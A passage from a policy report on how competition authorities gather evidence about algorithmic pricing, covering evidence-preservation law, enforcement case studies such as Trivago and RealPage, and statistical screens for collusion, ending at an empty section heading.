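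If the records do not exist, more effort will not help much. The chain's engineers could study the agent and write down their best theory of why it charged £118. But the chain risks a fine for misleading the authority if it presents a guess as fact, and risks nothing if it admits that it does not know, so a careful lawyer will recommend admitting it. The penalties usefully discourage invented explanations, but they also give the chain no reason to look for a real one.

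Under the Commission's inspection rules, a company must preserve evidence, including any logs, once it learns of the inspection decision, and this duty continues after the inspectors leave. Deleting records, even through negligence, may count as obstruction. In 2024 the Commission fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million because a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages with a competitor during an inspection. The UK duty starts earlier, when a person knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating or is likely to investigate.

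Software can destroy evidence automatically. Suppose the chain's pricing system retrains itself every Sunday night and overwrites the previous version, and inspectors arrive on a Wednesday. Staff must then stop the next update or save a copy first, and if they forget, the company may have obstructed the inspection. The 40 or so versions overwritten earlier in the year are already gone, and losing them broke no rule that the Commission enforces under Regulation 1/2003. Only a prior duty to keep logs would have saved them.

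When the history is missing, the authority might try to recreate it by giving a running copy of the system last March's inputs and seeing what price it sets. Under the inspection note, the company's staff may have to run commands "to gather information", and the Commission could argue that a pricing query is such a command. The company could reply that Article 20 covers only existing records, whereas a query creates a new one. The note does not settle this, because it is for information only and does not bind anyone's reading of the law.

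Inspectors might also want to question an LLM agent directly, but their power to ask for explanations covers a company's representatives and members of staff, and an agent is neither. If the agent answered anyway, its answer would be another output for the authority to interpret. The company would presumably ask to correct that answer, as it already can when an employee not authorised to speak for it answers inspectors' questions.

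### Suppliers and servers abroad

A British hotel chain that rents its model from an American developer has no weights to give the CMA, and it may not have full logs. What it can obtain depends largely on its contract with the developer. Demands from American authorities cover material within a company's "control", so a customer with a contractual right to its logs may have to use it. If the customer has no such right, the authority has to approach the supplier.

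Courts have recently been fairly helpful to authorities seeking documents from abroad. In a cartel investigation, the CMA asked the German parent companies of BMW and Volkswagen for documents, and both resisted. The UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal sided with the companies in 2023, but the Court of Appeal reversed its ruling in January 2024. The 2024 Act has since expressly provided for notices to people abroad. In the EU, the Commission used its foreign subsidy rules, which give it inspection powers similar to those it has in competition cases, to demand mailboxes that the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech kept on servers in China. Nuctech's European subsidiaries argued that they had no access to the data and that complying could break Chinese law. EU judges refused twice, in 2024 and 2025, to suspend the demand while the main case went ahead.

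Both disputes involved groups with a substantial local business. A small foreign developer with no office or assets in Europe could ignore a request for information at little risk. Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026) reports that a Commission proposal of 11 November on consumer law would make non-EU companies appoint a legal representative in the bloc to cooperate with authorities. Regulation 1/2003 contains no such duty, so for now the Commission might get more information from the developer's customers.

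### The right not to incriminate oneself

Companies under investigation in the EU have a limited right to silence. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not force a company to give answers that would admit an infringement, although the company must still supply facts and existing documents that may be used against it. The Commission may therefore ask the hotel chain which competitors' prices its agent received, but may not require it to explain why it let the agent coordinate with its rivals.

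This limit matters less for AI systems than for people. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the privilege against self-incrimination does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or a blood sample. Logs and weights seem to fit that description. The result of a compelled test is harder to classify, because it does not exist until the authority asks for it. But the company does not choose the result, so a court might well treat it like a breath test. An explanation written by the company's engineers is closer to testimony and is also less reliable evidence.

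The rules elsewhere are more favourable to authorities. In the United States, a corporation has no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, although its employees do. In Australia, even an individual cannot refuse to answer a section 155 notice because the answer might be self-incriminating, but the law restricts the use of those answers in criminal proceedings.

### Necessity, proportionality and trade secrets

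An authority also has to justify what it asks for. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a long and detailed information request to HeidelbergCement because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The Commission also needs sufficiently serious evidence before it can inspect a firm. It inspected the tyre maker Michelin, relying partly on tyre companies' public calls with investors. In 2025 the General Court upheld most of the inspection decision but annulled it for one period in which the evidence was too weak. An authority that has noticed only that hotel prices in Leeds rose together may struggle to meet this standard.

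American law is less restrictive. In *United States v Morton Salt* (1950), a case about reports the FTC had demanded from salt producers, the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely because it suspects the law is being broken, or "just because it wants assurance that it is not". The demand must be reasonably relevant and not too indefinite.

A demand for model weights would test these limits. The weights are often a developer's most valuable asset, and thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model. A developer could reasonably argue that the authority does not need the weights if it can query the model under supervision. That argument seems strong if the authority wants to know how the system behaves, but weaker if it suspects that the developer has since changed the model. The authority might sensibly order access to a preserved version on the developer's own servers.

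A firm can rarely refuse to give an authority information just because it is secret. The law protects trade secrets mainly by restricting how they are used and disclosed after they are handed over. Under Regulation 1/2003, officials must not disclose confidential material and may use it only for the purpose for which they collected it, so the Commission could not build a library of seized pricing models to try out in other cases. Companies accused of an infringement can see the Commission's file, except for rivals' business secrets, but the Commission may disclose even those if it needs them to prove its case.

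That exception creates a problem in collusion cases. If the evidence is how two hotels' pricing systems react to each other, each hotel needs to examine the other's system to defend itself. But a hotel that knows exactly how its rival's software responds to a price cut can coordinate with it more easily. The usual solution is to let only outside lawyers and economists see the material, under a duty of confidence.

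### The unpublished revision of Regulation 1/2003

The European Commission has been preparing to update the regulation since 2022. Its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025), a July consultation document, acknowledges that the existing powers are less effective now that paper records are dwindling and digital data "is exploding". The Commission planned an impact assessment by the third quarter of 2026. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the proposal was due in the same quarter, that the European Parliament would be consulted late that year, and that member states would agree from 2027.

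The proposal appears to be late. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) still described the regulation as under review, and there was no sign of a published text by early December. What the EU will do about digital evidence is therefore known only from the options in the consultation:

- The Commission could order a company to preserve digital and physical information, as a power in its own right.
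- It could inspect all business records wherever the company stores them, without having to enter a building.
- It could summon people and question them.

A preservation order would be the most useful of these for AI. The Commission could send one to a hotel chain, and perhaps its software supplier, as soon as it became suspicious. That could stop the Sunday-night overwriting months before an inspection. Remote inspection would suit systems that exist only in the cloud. The power to summon people would match the CMA's, although the witnesses might have little to say. The consultation document does not mention algorithms or AI, and none of its options would let the Commission order a test or make a company record decisions it does not already record.

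To save time, the document also suggests giving outside advisers access to the confidential file, which would strengthen the usual solution for trade secrets. If the file contained two competitors' pricing models, this access might also be the only way to hold a fair hearing.

According to the European Commission's web page *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, the consultation closed in October 2025 and a stakeholder workshop followed in December. The Commission counted more than 80 contributions, which the law firm Hogan Lovells found divided between support for stronger digital tools and calls for tighter limits on their scope. *Reform of Regulation 1/2003*, by the law firm Noerr, reports that supporters of preservation orders expect more legal certainty and quicker investigations, while companies fear extra IT costs. That concern is reasonable for AI, because saving one model is cheap but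 saving every version of a system that changes after each sale, with all its inputs, may not be. An order would have to specify how often to save a copy.

### What insiders can still report

Leniency programmes depend on each cartel member's fear that another will confess first and escape the fine. If two firms' pricing systems have learned on their own to keep prices high, no one at either firm has a secret deal to confess. And if such tacit collusion is lawful, there is no penalty to escape.

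Rewards for informants have a similar limit. Since July 2025 the US Justice Department has offered people who report antitrust crimes up to 30% of the resulting criminal fine, if the fine is at least $1 million. That can be far more than the CMA's maximum of £250,000, but the programme pays only when there is a crime.

Insiders can still be useful without knowing why the system chose a price. An engineer may know that the firm switched off a setting because it had led to price cuts. A salesperson at a software supplier may have told hotels that their competitors used the same product. Someone in the finance department may have noticed that rivals now followed every increase, and may remember who decided to leave the system alone. Insiders also know where the backups are and when the firm deletes its logs. With a tip like that, an authority can name the right files in its first request and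 can show a court better grounds for its suspicion.

A firm considering whether to apply for leniency faces new problems if its strategy is set by an opaque agent. Since 2022, the Justice Department has required applicants to report promptly once they discover the illegal conduct. If an internal review finds that the agent never undercuts one particular rival, the firm's lawyers may not be able to tell whether they have discovered a cartel or a quirk of the software. In the EU, an applicant normally has to end its part in the cartel immediately, and it must not have destroyed evidence while considering an application. Retraining the agent would end the firm's part in the cartel, but it might also destroy evidence unless someone saved the old version.

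If the firm does apply, the authority may get more than it could have demanded. Applicants have to cooperate fully and continuously, and many will be eager to please. The hotel chain could give the Commission a working copy of its agent and let officials run whatever tests they liked. Nobody would then have to settle whether Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to require either.

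## What happened when authorities investigated algorithms

Authorities investigated algorithms long before firms had LLM agents. In some cases they hardly needed to examine the software, because the people who ran it had described the plan in e-mails. In others they had to work out what a ranking or pricing system did from its code, its data or its effects on the market.

### A cartel proved from e-mails

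The British poster cartel began after Trod complained that GB eye, its supplier, was undercutting it on Amazon's UK marketplace. According to the CMA's *Case 50223* (2016), the decision that ended the investigation, the two firms agreed in March 2011 to stop undercutting each other. The agreement did not apply where a third seller was cheaper than both.

GB eye first changed its prices by hand in a trial of 30 products, but it sold thousands of products and soon bought repricing software. The software normally set GB eye's price 25p below the cheapest competitor's. An employee entered Trod's seller number under "rule 55", which made the software match Trod's price instead. If Trod charged £3.99 and nobody was cheaper, GB eye charged £3.99 too. If another seller charged £3.75, GB eye could go down to £3.50. Trod already used different software, and when the deal began it had added GB eye to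 that software's "ignore list" so that its usual undercutting rule would skip GB eye's offers.

GB eye confessed in July 2015. The CMA then interviewed three people at the company, copied its files, searched Trod's offices and the home of one of its officers, and demanded documents from two of Trod's software suppliers. The best evidence was in the e-mails, where the GB eye employee told his colleagues the day after the deal that Trod had "agreed not to undercut us on Amazon". The suppliers' records backed this up. A Trod manager had complained to one supplier that its program was failing to ignore GB eye.

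Trod admitted the infringement, and the CMA issued its decision in August 2016, 13 months after GB eye came forward. The CMA did not fine GB eye. According to the CMA's *Online sales of posters and frames* (2016), it fined Trod £163,371, and Trod's managing director agreed not to act as a director of any UK company for five years.

Rule 55 and the ignore list were useful evidence because each named the competitor that the software was set not to undercut. A program that had learned by itself not to undercut Trod would contain no such entry, and no one would have needed to write to a competitor to fix the settings.

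### Google Shopping: billions of search results

Comparison shopping sites collect offers for a product from many online shops. Google owned one of these sites as well as the search engine that sent customers to competing sites. From 2008 it showed its own service at or near the top of its European search results. Rival sites appeared only among the ordinary results, where Google's ranking algorithms pushed them down. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google Shopping the General Court takes its position* (2021) names the algorithm change known as Panda as one cause. Google did not apply the ordinary ranking to its own service. On average, even the highest-ranked rival appeared only on page four.

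According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2017), a press release on the decision, investigators collected 5.2 terabytes of Google's actual search results, covering about 1.7 billion queries, along with internal documents, traffic and financial data, and answers to questionnaires sent to several hundred companies. The search data average about 3 kilobytes per query, roughly a page or two of plain text. That is enough for a list of results but probably not for a record of how Google calculated each ranking.

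The Commission still had to show that a low position harmed the rivals. Google's top ordinary result received about 35% of clicks, and the first result on page two about 1%. Relevance alone did not explain this gap, because experiments showed that moving the top result to third place cut its clicks by about half. The Commission also found that traffic to Google's shopping service had grown 45-fold in the UK since the conduct began, while some rival sites had suddenly lost 85% of their traffic there and up to 92% in Germany. It concluded that other factors could not explain these drops.

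Documents helped the Commission show a motive. In 2006 someone at Google wrote that Froogle, as the shopping service was then called, "simply doesn't work". But the Commission could have shown the difference in treatment without that statement, and it did not have to explain why a particular site was on page four on a particular day.

The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and ordered it to treat rival services the same as its own, leaving Google to decide how. The General Court (2021) largely upheld the decision and did not require the Commission to reconstruct what would have happened without the conduct. The Court of Justice confirmed the abuse in September 2024. Clifford Chance's *Google Shopping CJEU judgment* (2024) notes that a dominant firm does not automatically break the law by favouring its own service, and that an authority needs further circumstances that show harm to competition.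 The Digital Markets Act now directly prohibits gatekeepers from favouring their own services in rankings.

The case took more than 14 years. Complaints began in November 2009. Google offered three sets of commitments in 2013 and 2014, and the Commission was inclined to accept the third until 19 complainants responded. The decision came in June 2017 and the final judgment more than seven years later. Software retrained every week would have gone through almost 400 versions between the first complaint and the decision.

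### How Amazon chose which seller to feature

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, software picks one offer for the "Buy Box", the panel with the button that most customers use to buy. Italy's competition authority began investigating Amazon in April 2019 and fined it €1.13 billion in December 2021. The authority found that Amazon had reserved important advantages for sellers who paid for its warehousing and delivery service. These included the Prime label and a better chance of winning the Buy Box.

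The OECD cites this case as one where the authority could hardly avoid having to understand the algorithm. Amazon might reply that its software favours sellers who deliver quickly, and that sellers who use its warehouses deliver quickly. To test that reply, an authority has to compare sellers who perform equally well. If two sellers offer the same kettle for €30 with next-day delivery, and the software nearly always picks the one that uses Amazon's warehouse, delivery speed cannot be the reason.

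The Italian authority ordered Amazon to offer the same benefits to any seller who met fair delivery standards, with a monitoring trustee overseeing compliance. In 2025 a court in Rome upheld the finding of abuse but rejected part of the penalty, and the authority cut the fine to about €752 million.

In 2019 the European Commission began to examine whether Amazon's retail business was using private data about the independent sellers on its marketplace. It analysed a sample of more than 80 million transactions and about 100 million product listings. In November 2020 it opened a second investigation, into the Buy Box and Prime. Both investigations ended in December 2022 with legally binding commitments. Amazon promised to keep the sellers' private data out of its retail decisions, treat all sellers equally when choosing the Buy Box winner, and display a second offer if it differed enough from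 the first in price or delivery. The promises last five or seven years.

The Commission imposed no fine and did not find that Amazon had broken the law. Commitments got sellers a remedy much sooner than the Google case did. But they leave little public evidence of how the algorithm weighed one seller against another, so they are less useful to the next authority with a similar case.

### A restaurant ranking in Japan

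Kakaku.com runs Tabelog, a popular Japanese site that scores restaurants. In 2019 it changed its scoring algorithm, and the scores of many chain restaurants fell. Hanryumura, which runs a chain of Korean barbecue restaurants, sued for damages. It relied on a Japanese rule against abusing a superior bargaining position, which can apply to firms that are not dominant. The Japan Fair Trade Commission gave the court its opinion on the law but was not a party to the case.

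In Hanryumura's lawsuit against Kakaku.com, the court asked Kakaku.com to disclose part of its algorithms, the OECD reports. The Tokyo District Court awarded Hanryumura ¥38.4 million in June 2022. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in January 2024 because it accepted that Kakaku.com had a legitimate reason for changing its algorithms.

The disclosure helped to establish what had changed, but the appeal depended on why Kakaku.com had changed it. The company could explain its reasons because people there had made the decision. If a learning system had started to mark down chains by itself, both Hanryumura's claim of a bad purpose and Kakaku.com's claim of a good one would have been harder to prove.

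### Trivago: the code, the experts and one simple count

The fullest public account of an authority examining how an algorithm works comes from a consumer protection case against Trivago, whose website compares hotel prices from many online booking sites. Trivago's Australian television advertisements promised to help people find "the ideal hotel for the best price". For each hotel, the site showed one offer in large green type, known in the case as the Top Position Offer. Booking sites bid the amount they would pay Trivago each time a user clicked on one of their offers. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) alleged that Trivago chose the green offer mainly by the size of this payment.

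According to the OECD, the ACCC's data scientists worked on the case from beginning to end. They drafted the demands for the source code and for data on the system's inputs and outputs. They then read the code line by line and calculated some basic statistics. This took a lot of work, but it persuaded the ACCC that it had a case, and the ACCC sued in August 2018.

Trivago's written answers to the ACCC had gaps because it did not record how many people searched its Australian site or how often they clicked the button for more deals. It supplied figures for browsing sessions instead. Over 13 months, users clicked on a green offer in about 20 million sessions but opened the longer list of deals in only 4.7 million. The judge accepted these figures as support for the ACCC's argument about how prominent the green offer was.

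The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020) explains the algorithm as far as confidentiality allowed. The algorithm gave every offer a composite score, and the offer with the highest score appeared in green. The inputs included the room price, the payment per click, a "priority modifier" that adjusted the payment, and the hotel's past prices and click rates. Offers with a payment below a minimum did not appear on the site.

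Each side hired a computer science expert. Both experts studied data from three dates and four Australian cities, but they came to very different conclusions about which inputs mattered:

| Expert | Method | Importance of payment per click | Importance of room price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bajanov, for the ACCC | Explain which offers actually won | 53% to 59% | About 1% |
| Parkes, for Trivago | Change the inputs and see which offer would win | 34% to 45% | 46% to 60% |

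Bajanov trained a separate machine-learning model to predict the winning offers and measured which inputs that model relied on. Parkes varied the inputs to Trivago's own scoring formula. Suppose four sites offer the same room for between $200 and $201 and pay between 50 cents and $2 per click. The site that pays most will usually win, so the payment seems to explain almost everything. But if that site raised its price to $300, it would probably lose, so price also matters a great deal. Parkes compared this to flats in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same amount because nobody would visit an overpriced one. An analyst who looked only at the flats people chose might conclude that natural light mattered more than rent.

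The experts agreed that each method was valid for the question it addressed and that neither expert had made a mistake in applying their own. The judge, Mark Moshinsky, did not choose between the methods. He noted that the payment was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures.

The experts also agreed that the green offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings. When a more expensive offer won, the difference in payment to Trivago explained the choice better than any other factor. In 95.9% of these cases, the winning advertiser paid Trivago more per click than the advertiser with the cheapest offer.

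The 66.8% figure makes the practice look more costly to customers than it usually was. The green offer was within 1% of the cheapest price in 63.1% of listings, and more than 10% above it in only about one in nine. The figure also included offers that Trivago had filtered out and users never saw. But Trivago had presented the green offers as the cheapest or as better in some other way, and the figure was strong evidence that this was often untrue.

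The priority modifier depended heavily on a "landing page score". Trivago had told booking sites and the ACCC that this score measured the quality of a booking site's web page. Neither expert had been able to examine how Trivago calculated it, and Trivago called none of its employees to testify, so the judge refused to accept that the score worked as described. A firm with an opaque system could often be in the same position, since its account of the system may be only a belief about how the system behaves.

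The trial took five days in September 2019, and the court ruled for the ACCC the following January. The court dismissed Trivago's appeal in November 2020 (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*). In April 2022, more than four years after the ACCC's information request, the Federal Court of Australia set the penalty at A$44.7 million (*Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, 2022). The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had suggested no more than A$15 million. Users had clicked about 57 million times on green offers that were not the cheapest.

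The OECD treats the case as a sign that authorities can investigate "black box" systems. It is a good example of how to run an investigation, but Trivago's system was not very opaque. The system used a scoring formula with known inputs and weights, although one part, a prediction of how likely users were to click, may have been learned from data. The simple count would have worked on a far more opaque system, because it needed only the offers and the winners. But it worked so well because the ACCC had to prove only that customers had been misled. In a collusion case, the equivalent would be to count how often the price was above the competitive level, and nobody has a list of competitive prices to check against.

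### RealPage and the landlords' private data

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, and six large landlords became defendants in January 2025. According to the complaint, competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their leases, including rents and occupancy, and the software used the pooled data to recommend what each should charge. This is the hub-and-spoke scenario, with RealPage as the hub.

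The complaint described the software in detail but also relied heavily on internal documents and sworn testimony. It quoted a landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' proprietary data to suggest rents, and who called this "classic price fixing".

Mohan (2026), a British lawyer, draws lessons for software firms and their customers from two settlements that the Justice Department proposed in late 2025. Competitors that share a pricing algorithm may be coordinating unlawfully even if each can override its recommendations. The risk is greater if the software accepts recommendations automatically or makes them awkward to refuse. Some of the software's safeguards can also create legal risk. For example, a "sold-out" mode stops recommending lower prices after the landlord reaches a target, even if some flats are still empty.

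RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement in November 2025, without a fine or an admission of wrongdoing. Its main terms were:

- The software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage has to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned the prices of competing users.
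- It has to stop collecting private data through market surveys, and stop discussing trends based on such data at its meetings with customers.
- It has to accept a monitor appointed by the court and cooperate in the case against the landlords.

The data terms in RealPage's settlement with the Justice Department work well for opaque software because a monitor can check which data go into a model, and how old they are, without being able to explain any particular rent. But the terms do not directly prevent a model from learning to keep rents high from the rents that competitors advertise publicly. Because RealPage settled 15 months after the department sued, the department never had to prove at trial how the software had affected rents.

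### Hotel chains and their data supplier

In February 2026 the CMA opened a somewhat similar investigation into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar. It suspects that the three hotel chains shared competitively sensitive information through CoStar's data tool, STR. Hotels use STR to compare themselves with their local market. Hospitality Today's *UK regulator examines how hotels use STR benchmarking data* (2026) lists the measures as occupancy, average daily rate and revenue per available room.

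The concern is that these figures could make competitors' prices easier to predict, which depends largely on how detailed the reports are. A hotel could learn quite a lot from last week's average for three nearby rivals, but last year's average for 200 hotels in Manchester would tell it almost nothing about any one of them. The CMA can trace who supplied which figures and who received them, regardless of whether a person or a program then set the room price.

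The CMA scheduled information gathering from February to August 2026, according to its case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026). As of June, it had not decided whether it had enough evidence to issue a statement of objections, which sets out its provisional case against a firm. It may still drop the investigation.

### Amazon's pricing tool in Turkey

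Turkey's competition authority came closer to examining whether pricing software leads sellers to coordinate. In October 2023 it opened an investigation into Amazon and two local marketplaces, Trendyol and Hepsiburada. All three offered independent sellers a tool that changed their prices automatically. *The Turkish Competition Board Clears Amazon Turkey*, written by the law firm Gide and published in June 2026, describes how the cases ended.

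The authority inspected all three companies and obtained extensive data and internal documents. Trendyol and Hepsiburada offered commitments, which the authority's Board accepted. Amazon withdrew its offer and argued that its tool was optional and good for competition. It also announced it would discontinue the tool in Turkey, but the Board continued the case.

The officials handling the case recommended a fine. The Board also consulted the authority's economists, who examined the tool's rules, how often sellers used it, and how prices moved over time for selected products and sellers. The tool followed fixed rules, and sellers used it relatively little and only intermittently. The economists found no evidence that it had made prices rigid or led sellers to coordinate. But they warned that rules for matching another seller's price could raise the risk of coordination if more sellers used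 them consistently. The Board found too little evidence of an illegal agreement or concerted practice and imposed no fine.

This is good evidence that a little-used tool with simple rules did not do much harm. It is weaker evidence about learning systems, which may respond to one another in ways nobody wrote into a rule. The economists also studied only selected products, so they might have missed coordination on others.

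### Cases that are not yet public

The European Commission is also investigating algorithmic pricing but has revealed little about its investigations. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported in March 2026 that Commission officials had confirmed several confidential investigations. The Commission was also preparing a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion. Dutch and Italian authorities had opened investigations into airlines that use dynamic or algorithmic pricing. Germany had prohibited a major online platform from using algorithmic controls to influence independent sellers' prices, treating the practice as an abuse of dominance.

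### What decided the cases

| Case | What mattered most | Result | Time to that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK posters | E-mails and a confession | Fine | 13 months from the confession |
| Google Shopping | Unequal treatment and measured effects on traffic | Fine, upheld in court | 7½ years to the decision, almost 15 to the final judgment |
| Amazon, Italy | How the platform treated users of its delivery service | Fine, later reduced | 2 years 8 months to the original fine |
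| Amazon Buy Box, European Commission | Concerns about selection rules | Commitments | About 2 years |
| Kakaku.com | Partial disclosure of the algorithm, then the reason for changing it | Damages, reversed on appeal | About 3½ years from the lawsuit to the appeal ruling |
| Trivago | A readable formula and a count of its results | Penalty | More than 4 years from the information request |
| RealPage | Documents and flows of private data | Proposed settlement | 15 months from the lawsuit |
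| Amazon, Turkey | Fixed rules, low use and no measured coordination | Cleared | At most 2 years 8 months |

None of these cases was about a strategy that an AI system had developed by itself. GB eye's employee entered Trod's number under rule 55, and Google's staff exempted its shopping service from the ordinary ranking. RealPage's models did learn from data, but people had decided to pool the landlords' private information and had designed the features that resisted price cuts. The Turkish tool applied rules that sellers selected. The published record therefore gives little guidance on what an authority would do if nobody had chosen the conduct it objected to. One of the Commission's confidential investigations could involve such conduct, but there is no public sign of it.

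The absence of such cases is only weak evidence that autonomous collusion is rare. The poster investigation started with a confession and the Google one with complaints from rivals. If software had learned to keep prices high, nobody would have a cartel to confess, and competitors who benefited would have no reason to complain. Customers might notice they were paying more, but they would not know why. An authority would probably have to detect the collusion from prices, and of these investigations, only the Turkish one relied mainly on looking for coordination in them.

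## Testing prices and decision records for signs of collusion

Petrol stations and online shops publish their prices, so an authority can look for signs of collusion before it contacts any firm. It can run a stronger test with a seller's decision log, which records the pricing system's inputs, outputs, version and settings for each decision. If it also has copies of the competing systems, it can work out how they would react to prices that never occurred. Authorities have checked public prices for collusion for years, but the evidence for the newer methods comes almost entirely from simulations.

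### What public prices can reveal

A screen is a statistical search of market data for patterns that justify a closer look. Harrington and Imhof (2022), in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning*, recommend screening for suspicious behavior by firms rather than for markets that seem suited to collusion. A market with two sellers and identical products is ideal for a cartel, but probably only a small fraction of such markets have one.

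One classic sign of collusion is steady prices. While a cartel in frozen perch was operating, the standard deviation of the price was about 2% of its average, compared with almost 10% after the cartel ended. Changes in costs do not explain the difference. Human cartels keep prices steady partly because the members have to talk before they change anything. Two pricing programs could raise and lower their prices together every hour without talking, so a screen for steady prices might miss them. The OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022) warns that behavioural screens are more likely to miss collusion in settings they were not designed for.

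Tests for structural breaks, which are abrupt changes in the way prices are set, may work better for software. The obvious date to test is the day the last seller in a market switched to an algorithm. *Cartel screens* (2018), by the economics consultancy Oxera, points out that such a test requires an industry that is already under suspicion and a period in which the break probably happened. The end of collusion is often easier to spot than the beginning, because a cartel can raise its prices gradually but cannot control how it collapses. When a cartel supplying generic drugs to Mexico's largest public health provider broke up, prices fell so sharply that the drop was visible on a simple graph. A software outage might have a similar effect. If margins in a town fell during the week that one station's program was offline, and recovered when it came back, an authority would have good reason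 to investigate.

Margins are usually more informative than prices, because higher costs can explain higher prices. For petrol, an authority can subtract a wholesale price from the pump price and compare the margin with those in similar towns. This comparison becomes less useful as the same software spreads to those towns.

An authority can also look at how sellers respond to one another's price cuts. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, a forced price cut led to a brief price war, after which both prices climbed back. Outside a simulation, the authority has to wait until a seller cuts its price for some other reason, such as clearing old stock. If the rival matches the cut within minutes, that could be punishment or ordinary competition. If both prices then climb back, that is more suspicious, but it may just mean that the stock has sold out. And if collusion is working well, nobody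 cuts prices and there is no response to observe.

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test for Q-learning programs that uses only market prices. The test treats each firm's choice of program settings as a move in a larger game and checks whether those settings are the best reply to the other firm's. One step checks whether average prices are near the bottom of the possible range, and another compares the statistical distributions of the two firms' prices. This could catch firms that tune their software to collude, but an authority looking at two petrol stations would seldom know that both used Q-learning, or where the bottom of the range was.

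### Common costs and other false alarms

Suppose the wholesale price of petrol rises by 6 cents a litre on Monday, and by evening both stations have raised their pump prices by 6 cents. A screen for prices that move together would flag them, although neither station earns more per litre. A screen for margins would not flag them, but it can correct only for costs that the authority can see. If the company that processes both stations' card payments raised its fee by 1 cent a litre without the authority knowing, and the stations passed it on, their margins would seem to have risen together.

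Changes in demand can look like collusion too. A big concert in Leeds raises the price of nearly every hotel room in the city for one night. *Value of screening tools in cartel cases* (2023) gives the example of firms leaving a market. Prices then rise, and the data may not show whether the cause is weaker competition or a new cartel. Harrington and Imhof reply that a screen only has to pick out markets for further investigation, and that a cost or demand factor behind a large price movement should not be hard to find. That is convincing for a sudden jump in the price of one chemical, but less so for an extra 2% on thousands of products in an online shop.

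False alarms matter because collusion is probably uncommon. Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local petrol markets, of which 20 are collusive, and its screen catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It would flag 16 collusive markets and 49 innocent ones, so about three in four investigations would be wasted. Korea's authority had a similar problem when its bid-rigging screen gave high scores to too many tenders.

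Machine learning can reduce such errors by combining several screens, but the usual approach needs examples already labelled as collusive or competitive. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) compares collusive and competitive periods in two Italian cases, Campania and Brindisi. The number of accepted offers differed clearly between the periods in each case. When the researchers pooled the cases, one of their two statistical tests no longer found a significant difference, possibly because the usual number of offers accepted differed so much between the two places. Pooling human cartels with autonomous software could cause bigger problems, and no authority has yet published a proven case of autonomous collusion to use as a labelled example.

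Some collusion would go undetected even with better data on costs. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) reports a form of profitable coordination that price-level tests cannot detect.

Even when a screen correctly flags collusion, it does not show whether the firms formed a cartel or colluded tacitly. The OECD therefore treats screens mainly as a way to start and prioritise investigations, and says they rarely prove a breach. In South Africa, a screen of the cement industry produced enough evidence for a surprise inspection, which led cartel members to apply for leniency.

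### Calibrated regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose a test that an authority can apply to one seller at a time, using that seller's own log. It measures calibrated regret, also called swap regret. This is how much more the seller would have earned by replacing each price it used, whenever it used it, with the best alternative:

calibrated regret = maximum over replacement rules f of (1/T) Σ [u_t(f(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

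T is the number of rounds in the log, and p_t is the price the seller charged in round t. u_t(p) is the profit the seller would have made in that round at price p, which equals the price minus the unit cost, multiplied by the sales at that price. A replacement rule f maps each price to the one to charge instead, for example "whenever the price was 3, charge 2". The sum is the total extra profit from following the rule, and the auditor looks for the rule that would have earned the most.

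The two petrol stations show why low regret counts as evidence against collusion. Either could have earned $60 more on any one day by cutting its price, so each had a regret of at least $60 a day. The owners didn't cut prices because they feared retaliation, but the formula leaves retaliation out by taking the rival's price on each day as given. A competing station would already have made every cut that raised that day's profit, so its regret would be close to zero.

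This choice is central to the method. In 1988 the American judge Stephen Breyer, whom Hartline and colleagues quote, doubted that a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices. Calibrated regret turns that order into something an auditor can calculate. But it also means a seller can fail the test because of tacit collusion that is lawful. Hartline and colleagues see the test as a basis for new legal standards.

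A seller can pass the test whatever its rivals do, because there are known algorithms whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero in any market. If every seller's regret is near zero, their prices approximate a correlated equilibrium, in which no seller could gain by systematically replacing one of its prices with another while its rivals carried on as before.

The test also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons. Hotels in a business district all know that demand is higher during the week. If each hotel charges more on Tuesdays because the higher price is its own best choice, it has no regret, however closely the hotels' prices match.

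It also matters that calibrated regret examines each price separately. A simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass a test based on that measure. In their example, prices lie between 0 and 1 and the seller's unit cost is 0.10. The seller can recognise customers who will not pay much and charges them 0.30, while it charges everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. It earns about 0.178 per customer. The best single price, about 0.52, would have earned slightly less, about 0.177, so the seller passes the simpler test. But it would have earned about 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, and calibrated regret measures that missed profit.

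### A worked example

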